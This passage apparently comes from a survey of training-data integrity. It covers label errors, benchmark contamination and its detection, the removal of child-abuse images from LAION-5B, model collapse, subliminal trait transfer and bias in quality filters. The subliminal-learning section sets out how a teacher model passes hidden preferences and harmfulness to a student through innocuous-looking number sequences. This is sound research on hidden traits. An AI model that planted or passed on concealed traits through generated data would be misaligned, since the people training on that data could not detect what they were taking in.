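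Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found much more harm. They checked 600 database questions from a widely used training set and corrected 372 of them (62%). Across five models, training on the corrected questions raised accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1% compared with training on the originals. In mathematics, training only on wrong answers gave accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on correct ones. Some earlier researchers had reported much smaller losses from wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers those researchers had treated as wrong were right.

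Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues decided afresh, each time the model met a problem, whether to reverse all its test results. If A is the correct training signal and p is the chance of a reversal, the average signal is:

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 20%, the average signal still points in the right direction, at 60% of its full strength. But a wrong answer in a fixed file is wrong every time, so repetition doesn't average it out. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment, the wrong answers also came from a model of the same type, and training strengthened mistakes the model was already inclined to make. The results that show harm are therefore a better guide to training on a signed answer key that contains mistakes.

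Developers can use other models to look for wrong answer keys. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) accepted a question if a model's answer matched the key. About 80% of questions passed on the first attempt and another 8% within four more. The remaining 12% would include both wrong keys and questions too hard for the model. Guo's ImageNet results suggest how mixed such a remainder can be. There, 61% of the pictures that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong had a wrong label, compared with 11% of all pictures. Developers who discard every failure lose some of the most useful examples, but if they keep only the failures to make a difficult dataset, they may collect mostly errors.

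### Labels written by models

Model-written labels can be good enough for training, and they are cheap. Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers on 24,774 TikTok comments that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had labelled for $28, and these did better than classifiers trained on 3,800 comments that people had labelled for $316. The advantage depended on asking GPT-5.2 the same two separate questions the human annotators had answered, one about the topic and one about hostility.

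The trained model also repeats many of the labelling model's errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studied models trained to find names in text, and found that the labelling model had also missed about 79% of the names that the trained model missed. An auditor with a record of the labelling model and its instructions would at least know which mistakes to look for.

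### Annotator agreement and reliability

A signed label file usually holds only the final answers. Richer provenance, with a record of who labelled each item, under what instructions, and what other annotators answered, lets an auditor estimate how reliable the labels are. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators agree, but two people who label nearly everything "car" will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

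κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators label the same 100 traffic clips. Both choose "truck" for 10 clips and "car" for 80. They disagree on the other 10, with each annotator choosing "truck" for five. Observed agreement is 90%. Each annotator chooses "truck" 15 times in total, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

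Six of the 10 clips that both annotators labeled "truck" could show vans, which the buyer wants in the "car" class. Both annotators would then be wrong about all six, and kappa would still be 0.61. They could even agree on all 100 clips, with a kappa of 1, and still mislabel every van. Kappa can't reveal a shared mistake, but reading the instructions might, for instance if they include vans in the "truck" class.

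Shared mistakes are common in practice. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) took the preferences on which three model judges were unanimous and compared them with the consensus of human annotators, where there was one. The two matched in only 77.4% of cases. Even in the 2021 audit, some corrections that all five workers supported were wrong. Volkov and colleagues note that majority voting reduces random errors but not systematic biases.

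Annotator identities and repeated judgements allow further checks. When each item has several labels, statistical methods can estimate how often each annotator is right and give the better ones more weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this for preferences. Asking the same person the same question twice shows whether the answer is stable. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent, even if the developer meant something else.

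An item's history can also show whether its label is correct. One ImageNet picture had the label "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from the North American sidewinder. Volkov's team traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which helped confirm that it showed a sidewinder.

### Correcting a fixed version

Once somebody has found errors in a dataset, a hash can identify the version they checked. Jin and Zhu's 62.8% error rate applies to one dataset's answers from 20 August 2025. The paper identifies that version by its git commit hash, which would change if the contents did. The maintainers updated the answers on 29 October, so the rate may not hold for later copies.

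Hashes of individual records could also help with corrections. Three of the ten datasets in the 2021 audit had no common numbering of items, so Northcutt's team had to publish index files to match corrections to examples. A correction list could instead give each record's hash, old label and new label. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded in similar detail what they changed in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, and why. They kept 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

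After labels are corrected, somebody has to sign the dataset again, as with the 1,000 traffic recordings. Until then, an automatic check will accept the file with the known errors and reject the corrected one. Maintainers may also prefer not to change a dataset, because scores on different versions are hard to compare. An audit of 150 items from *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, confirmed one faulty item, but the dataset's makers left the released version unchanged. Most researchers still use ImageNet's labels from 2012. Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can realistically finish labelling a dataset of that size in one pass, so its maintainers would have to sign it repeatedly. If each new signature also covered the previous version's hash and the list of changes, users could see which labels had changed and who had approved the changes.

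## Leaked test questions, unlawful images and machine-generated data

A corpus whose labels are all correct may still contain material that should not be there. Leaked test questions inflate a model's scores, unlawful images make the dataset illegal to hold, and machine-generated text can pass on faults of the model that wrote it. This material usually gets in by accident, unlike the poisoned documents described earlier, but integrity checks miss both for the same reason.

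### How test questions leak, and how auditors find them

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. If a model has trained on the questions, a high score may show only that it has seen them. Most benchmarks are public, so a crawler can pick them up from their makers' sites, or from forums and code repositories that quote them. Benchmark questions can also enter a corpus in text generated by another model. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval, a programming test, in a training set generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

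One of their examples shows how the detection methods differ. In a question from GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × $2 = $18. In the paraphrase, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three for her "morning meal", but the numbers and the answer are the same.

The simplest way to find leaked test questions is to hash every test question and every training record and look for matching hashes. This finds a record that consists of exactly the question, but it misses a forum post with the question in the middle.

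Most developers look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. GPT-3's developers counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination, and GPT-4's counted one of 50 characters. Either rule finds the question inside a forum post. But the duck question and its paraphrase share runs of at most four words, such as "muffins for her friends", so both rules miss the paraphrase. A four-word rule would catch it but would also flag every page that contains "at the farmers' market". Even a long match can be a false positive. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that share a long run of text because their multiple-choice options are identical.

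Meaning-based matching starts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The duck question and its paraphrase should score close to 1, the maximum, but other sums about eggs and markets may too. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more paraphrases. Yang and colleagues therefore use the score only to select the training items most similar to each test question, then ask a strong language model whether each item is the same question in other words.

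| Training item | Exact hash | 13-word overlap | Similarity search and model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duck question on its own | Found | Found | Found |
| The duck question inside a forum post | Missed | Found | Usually found |
| The paraphrase | Missed | Missed | Usually found |
| A Chinese translation | Missed | Missed | Found if the embedding model covers both languages |

### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

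In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed how much paraphrases could matter by rephrasing three whole benchmarks until word matching found no overlap, then training small open models on the rephrased versions.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on the rephrased test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
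| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. These experiments were a worst case, since the small models trained on every question, and did so 16 times in the MMLU experiment. But the researchers' detector found overlaps with 8% to 18% of HumanEval in parts of two popular corpora, RedPajama and StarCoder-Data.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the Olmo 3 corpus for "semantic duplicates", training items from which a model could learn to solve a particular test question. They searched 1% of the main training data and all the data for the later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems in a test from the programming-contest site CodeForces, and for every problem in MBPP,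 a test of basic Python. The Olmo team had filtered its data for test questions, but its procedure removed only 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. No other standard method removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 10.9% and 0.6% respectively.

These percentages depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. A training item counts even if it poses a more general problem that the same algorithm solves. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, an exercise so common that any large collection of code will include it. A test problem also counts as contaminated if only one of its many candidate matches is classified as a duplicate, so a few false alarms could raise the percentages. They could also be too low, because the language model that classified the matches missed 30% of one kind of CodeForces duplicate, and the search left out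 99% of the main training data.

The Olmo team's reinforcement-learning data contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the team had reported results. The team has since corrected this.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, into two halves of 125 questions. They wrote four variants of each question in one half and mixed these 500 items into a training set of 10,000, matching the rate per question they had estimated from the Olmo corpus. Three models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the half without variants than models trained without the added items, though for Olmo 3 part of the gap came from a decline in the model trained without them. In a separate experiment, training on MuSR variants did not improve Olmo's score on a related detective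 test. This is only weak evidence that the gain was specific to MuSR, because Olmo scored close to chance on the detective test throughout. Training on MBPP variants did improve results on HumanEval, so the model seems to have learned something more general from those.

Better search tools keep finding more leaked test questions. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search that tolerates changed words and works on corpora of trillions of tokens. It flagged 36 test questions that an exact search had not, and manual checks confirmed that some of them were in the corpus in different words.

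### The argument from dates

Dates can sometimes show that a corpus doesn't contain a test, without anyone having to search or even see the corpus. Suppose a developer enters a corpus's root hash in a trusted log on 1 March 2026, and a teacher writes a new mathematics test in April. The corpus cannot contain the test, or any paraphrase or translation of it, because everything in the corpus existed before the test did.

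The argument needs three premises:

- The log's date is right.
- Nobody had written the questions before that date.
- The model trained on this corpus and on nothing later.

The third premise requires separate evidence, since developers often add data in later training stages. The second is harder to establish than it looks, because a timestamp on the test gives only the latest date on which somebody could have written the questions, and the argument needs the earliest. Questions about events after 1 March would establish an earliest date, as would puzzles that a program generates from a random number first published after that date. Yang and colleagues call for fresh, one-time exams modelled on programming contests, and Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks whose makers keep replacing the questions. Both proposals make the second premise easier to meet.

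Even when all three premises hold, the corpus may contain the test's sources. If the teacher took the April questions from a 2019 textbook, the developer may have trained on the textbook, answers included. The corpus may also contain solutions to questions the teacher invented. Someone could independently think up the exercise of flattening a nested list in 2027, but the Olmo corpus already contains solutions to it. The argument therefore rules out a leak of the test but not earlier training on the same problems, and finding those problems in the corpus takes a search by meaning.

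A corpus committed *after* the test appeared may or may not contain it. For example, MBPP dates from 2021 and Olmo's web pages run to the end of 2024, so these dates don't show whether the corpus contains MBPP. Dates for individual documents can shorten the search, since pages crawled before the test existed cannot contain a leaked copy.

Records of origin help in the easiest cases. A developer who knows each document's web address can exclude the site where a benchmark's makers publish it. The records help less when a forum post quotes a test question or a set of model-written exercises paraphrases one, because the origin is unremarkable. A record of where each ZebraLogic puzzle came from might well have alerted the team, because the source was a benchmark the team itself used.

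### The unlawful images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was the largest open dataset for training image generators. According to a statement from LAION, the non-profit that published it, LAION's datasets contained more than 5.85 billion entries from Common Crawl and offered only links to images, not the images themselves. Before release, LAION ran filters intended to remove illegal content. Stability AI, which helped fund the dataset, used it for its image generator Stable Diffusion, and many others downloaded it.

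In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset linked to images of child sexual abuse, also called child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool whose perceptual hashes can match resized or compressed copies of an image. Child-protection organisations keep lists of these hashes for images they have already identified. Thiel also used cryptographic hashes, a search for pictures similar to those already found, and classifiers.

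Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the researchers did not view the abuse images. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. The Stanford report warned that anyone who had downloaded the pictures for the whole list, even in late 2023, possessed thousands of illegal images.

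LAION withdrew the dataset immediately and complained that it had learned of the findings from the press, one day before publication. 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed as early as 2021 that the data might contain unlawful images.

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links, and Thiel supplied more (LAION, 2024). LAION compared them with hashes of the pictures in its dataset and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outsiders had validated, which left about 5.5 billion entries.

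LAION could do this without opening any links because it already had the hashes. It had computed them a year earlier, in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues' work on poisoning, so that downloaders could detect substituted pictures.

| | Detecting changes | Recognising known images |
|---|---|---|
| What the hash is compared with | The value recorded earlier for the same file | A list of values for harmful images |
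| What a match means | The file is unchanged, so keep it | The image is on the list, so remove it |
| What a mismatch means | Somebody or something changed the file | The image is not on the list, or is an altered copy |

An unlawful picture in the original LAION-5B would have passed the first check if it had not changed since early 2023. The second check uses a hash to find every exact copy of an unlawful image, but it works only if somebody has already looked at that image and judged it unlawful.

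LAION's comparison used cryptographic hashes, so it could not recognise altered copies. LAION found only 1,714 matches for the 3,114 hashes Thiel supplied, perhaps because websites had compressed or replaced some of the pictures since LAION computed its own hashes. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but that bound covers only links that matched the lists. The dataset could also have linked to altered copies and to abuse images that no organisation had yet identified.

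LAION had a second safeguard for those. A classifier had scored every picture for unsafe content, and nearly all the known abuse images scored above 0.99. LAION removed about 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in their text. People who hold the old list can compare it with the new one and delete the difference, but nobody can pick out the 2,236 harmful links because LAION removed so many harmless ones with them.

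The lists were current to July 2024, so the claim that Re-LAION-5B is clean covers only material listed by then, and somebody has to repeat the comparison as the lists grow. Old copies of the dataset are also still a problem. After the cleaned release, Hugging Face employee yjernite asked a user of that data-sharing site, in *Legal issue(s)*, to update or remove what appeared to be the original version.

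### Where origin records help with unlawful images

LAION-5B had better provenance than most corpora, since every entry had a web address and came from Common Crawl. This did not keep unlawful images out, because some of them came from mainstream social media. Excluding every site that had ever hosted such an image would have removed much of the web. Dates wouldn't have helped either, because such an image is equally unlawful regardless of its date.

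Once Thiel had found the images, the researchers could report their addresses and have the pictures taken down. Without such addresses, reports can be hard to act on. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes how Amazon scanned its training data against a database of known abuse images in 2025 and sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports. Amazon removed the material before training but said it had no details of where its suppliers had got it. An NCMEC director said nothing could be done with the reports. Google and OpenAI also found such material in their scans. NCMEC said companies other than Amazon had sent far fewer reports, but with enough detail to act on.

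The number of reports is poor evidence of how much abuse material Amazon's data contained, because Amazon deliberately set its scanner to accept loose matches, which produced many false positives. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, adds that Amazon filed 380,000 of these reports in the first half of 2025 under a heading for generative AI. For six months, journalists and politicians took them as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images, though none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the matching file nor its hash.

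### Model collapse

Machine-generated text enters a corpus when crawlers collect it from the web and when developers add it because good human writing is scarce. Researchers disagree about how much harm it does.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about training on machine-generated data. The paper uses "model collapse" to describe what happens when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

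A small calculation shows why. Suppose one document in 1,000 is in a rare dialect. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them is in the dialect is:

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 37%

If the dialect is lost, no later model in the chain will write in it. Over five generations, the chance of losing it rises to about 73%. Real models also make errors in learning the frequencies, which can speed up or slow the loss.

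Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement for each passage, trained the next model on the replacements, and repeated the process. Later models still learned part of the task but predicted real text less well. They generated more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, and some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

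The replies focus on that last result. *Position* (2025), a paper on what model collapse means, distinguishes between replacing the previous data with each generation's output, which makes the error grow without limit, and adding that output to the original data, which doesn't. If each addition is as large as the original data, real text makes up only 10% of the total after nine rounds, and its share keeps falling towards zero. But every new model can still learn from the original dialect document.

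*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that other models can still collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a minimum weight for new real data that prevents collapse when developers keep collecting such data. But *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

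Some of these results are compatible because they use different definitions of collapse. Under the strictest definition, a model has collapsed if its error stops falling, even if the error never grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) still reported both that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that enough real data keeps models stable. Most of the theory also concerns many rounds of training with no quality control, whereas developers filter their training data.

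The largest practical test, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), covers a single round of training on machine-generated text. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used Mistral-7B to produce two kinds of text from Common Crawl: rewritten web pages, and new "textbooks" on topics taken from those pages. When data was plentiful, training on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text was 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone at reaching the same accuracy in predicting text. Training only on textbooks gave clearly worse results than web text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse. Kang and colleagues say the textbook mixtures show the pattern that collapse theory predicts, but the rewritten pages do not.

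A developer therefore could not decide whether to keep a document from the label "machine-generated" alone. Kang and colleagues' helpful and harmful texts came from the same generator and the same crawl, but differed in the instructions given to the generator. A useful record would include those instructions and the source text. Developers can have such records for data they generate themselves, but rarely for data from the web, where platforms often strip the credential field that marks AI-generated media.

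Dates give firmer evidence about machine-generated text. A corpus committed to a trusted log in 2018 cannot contain text from GPT-3 or any later model, though it may contain older machine translations and spam. It will also lack information about events after that date.

### Subliminal learning

Sometimes the identity of the generator matters even when its output looks harmless. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that have nothing to do with them, and *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models, in five steps:

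1. Instruct a model, the "teacher", to behave as if it loved a particular animal.
2. Have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction.
5. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' version, students of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Teachers that earlier training had made broadly harmful also passed on that harmfulness through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

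Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point. In a simplified version of the argument, a small change d to a model's parameters gives the teacher its trait, and a matrix J describes how the model's answers to the number prompts respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's answers then differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

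step = ε × JᵀJd

where ε is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the product of the step with d:

d · step = ε × |Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any prompts moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's or, at worst, at right angles to that direction. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different initial parameters, because its J is different.

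Several experiments support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen models on numbers from OLMo teachers, and OLMo models on numbers from Qwen teachers, using preferences for three animals. It concluded that no preference transferred in either direction. For example, a Qwen student of an OLMo teacher with a preference for tigers named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training.

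Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base model is not strictly necessary. They ran thousands of number-sequence experiments on small models and counted how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than all the control students, which had trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

| Teacher and student | Runs that exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
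|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these rates were well above chance, but transfer between different models was usually slight. For Pythia, the strongest transfer of this kind often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Sharing a base model mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, as in some common methods for training small models from large ones. In that setting, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

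Researchers also dispute how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained most of their students with LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it leaves a model's parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when it was empty, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on LoRA. Still, developers should not expect every trait to carry over.

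### Auditing generated data

A person reading the number sequences will find no mention of owls, and reading ordinary prose can reveal just as little about the teacher's preference. Gisler and colleagues had a dolphin-loving GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and used a second model to discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the sentences were insults about dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. The effect was weak for two of the five animals they tried, and not statistically significant for a third.

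Statistical analysis may reveal more than reading does. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the sequences with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An auditor could compare those frequencies with a neutral model's, but a surplus of some number would not by itself show that the trait involved elephants. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a method that recovers a teacher's trait from its data by searching for the instruction that best explains the data. It also presents its own method, which identifies the trait from changes in the student's parameters, without the data.

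Provenance is more useful for machine-generated data than for leaked questions or unlawful images. A developer who knows which model generated a dataset can avoid training a copy of that model on it, or can first test the generator for unwanted behaviour. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the generator may work where inspecting the content fails. The developer has to keep the record from the start, because outsiders can hardly reconstruct it. Shen and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to verify from a finished model whether and how its developer used synthetic data.

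The generator's name alone doesn't show whether the generator has the trait. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the dolphin-loving teacher and the neutral one were both GPT-4.1 nano, so a signed record naming only the model would have been true and identical for both datasets. A record that included the system prompt would have shown the difference. If the trait came from earlier training, the record would have to identify the exact version of the model, for instance by a hash of its parameters, and somebody would have to test that version.

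Such a test has to measure the right trait, and even then it may mislead. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on invented documents that described bears as people's favourite animal. Moving those statements from the end of each document to the beginning barely changed the teachers' preference for bears, but their students acquired much less of it. They conclude that predicting what a teacher will pass on requires examining its training data as well as its behaviour. The history of earlier models may matter too. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that in chains of models trained on one another's output, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly over later generations.

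## The values built into quality filters

Quality filters remove far more web data than the filters for leaked test questions and unlawful images, which account for a tiny part of what developers discard. FineWeb-Edu, a popular educational corpus, contains 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, which its builders had already cleaned and deduplicated. A classifier rejected the other 91%, using a standard of quality that someone had to choose.

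### How a filter scores a page

OpenAI used an early version of the method for GPT-3 in 2020. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt that filter from its published description:

1. Choose texts that count as good. The researchers took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.
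2. Take a random sample of Common Crawl for contrast, here 240 million words.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart by their words. This one was right 91.7% of the time on text it had not trained on.
4. Score every crawled page by the probability that it belongs with the good texts.
5. Keep the pages that score above a threshold. (GPT-3's developers used a softer rule that gave higher-scoring pages a better chance of selection.)

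Nobody tells the classifier what makes a text good, so it uses whatever separates the two sets. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier would assign to a page x:

score(x) = p_good(x) ÷ (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a page among the good texts and in the crawl. Suppose film reviews make up 4% of the good texts and 1% of the crawl, while recipes make up 1% of the good texts and 4% of the crawl. If the classifier could detect only the topic, every film review would score 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 and every recipe 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, however well written it was.

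The threshold can then turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in representation. Suppose two regions each supply 1,000 pages. Scores in both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, but the average is 0.50 in region A and 0.45 in region B.

| Threshold | Pages kept from A | Pages kept from B | B's share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
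| 0.5 | 500 | 369 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 252 | 159 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 23 | 10 | 30% |

The stricter the filter, the more the same gap of 0.05 matters.

Newer filters often replace the reference texts with a language model's ratings. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the FineWeb-Edu team had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team told Llama 3 to focus on school-level knowledge, to avoid favouring highly technical pages. It then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. The team chose this threshold based on results on a set of standard tests. The resulting corpus has a larger share of pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel.

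### Audits of text filters, 2021 to 2024

The C4 corpus, which Google built from one 2019 release of Common Crawl, used a cruder filter. It dropped every page containing any word from a list originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

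Dodge and colleagues also used software to estimate each document's dialect. The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures are rough because the software had learned the dialects from tweets and census data. The list also explains only part of the shortage of African American English in C4. The dialect made up 0.07% of C4's documents, and by the same estimates it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. Other causes could include the make-up of the web, the crawler's selection of pages or errors in the dialect software.

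Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers. These articles belong to one genre, and the researchers could link each school to census data about its area. Articles scored higher on average if the school was larger or its area was more urban, more educated or wealthier. Each effect was modest, but when they are combined, the statistical model predicts an average score about 11 percentage points higher for the first of the following two schools. The first has 2,000 pupils and is in a county that is 10% rural, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000. The second has 250 pupils and is in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

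The model explains only 14% of the variation between schools. The newspapers were also not a random sample, since they all used the same website template. Public schools scored slightly higher than private ones after adjustment for the other factors, so the filter did not favour privilege in every respect.

The filter's scores also disagreed with other standards of quality. News sites with high and low ratings for factual accuracy had similar scores. For essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Among Pulitzer-winning books, poetry and plays scored poorly.

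*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such results depend on the choice of reference texts. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page, took another page from each site and scored it with ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English. For most of the filters, they simulated two separate cutoffs, one keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages and the other removing only the bottom tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to the creators' occupations, the first cutoff would keep about 10% of each occupation's pages and the second would remove about 10%.

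| Texts that counted as good | A role the filter favoured, and the share kept | The role it removed most, and the share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Reddit-linked pages only | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Wikipedia only | Sopranos, 33% | Wedding planners, 21% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |

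The filters mostly sorted pages by topic. That may suit a developer who wants more journalism and less property advertising, but "quality" is a misleading name for it. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected them to favour organisations' more polished writing. They also found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output. The language detectors, however, disadvantaged some regions. Among English-language sites, one detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from sites associated with Eastern Asia as from sites associated with Northern Europe, partly because many of the Eastern Asian pages also contained text in another language.

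### Filtering images by their captions

Developers can filter image data with OpenAI's CLIP model, which turns a picture and its caption into two lists of numbers. The filter keeps the pair if the lists are similar enough. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a public collection, and kept the most similar 30%, as CommonPool's creators had done.

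Pairs with English captions passed 48% of the time, as expected, since CLIP was trained on English captions. Captions mentioning gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those mentioning other groups. In a sample of about 11,000 pictures showing a single face, Amazon's face-analysis software labelled 59% of the people as male before filtering and 62% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed a larger share of a group that was already smaller.

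The filter did not disadvantage every smaller group. When the researchers used CLIP's own representation of the faces to group them by race, pictures in the "Black" group passed most often and those in the "Asian" group least often. Software that guesses gender or race from a face makes many mistakes, so small differences deserve little weight. The result for captions relies on keywords rather than face analysis, but the keywords may not describe the person in the picture.

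### Audits from 2025 and 2026

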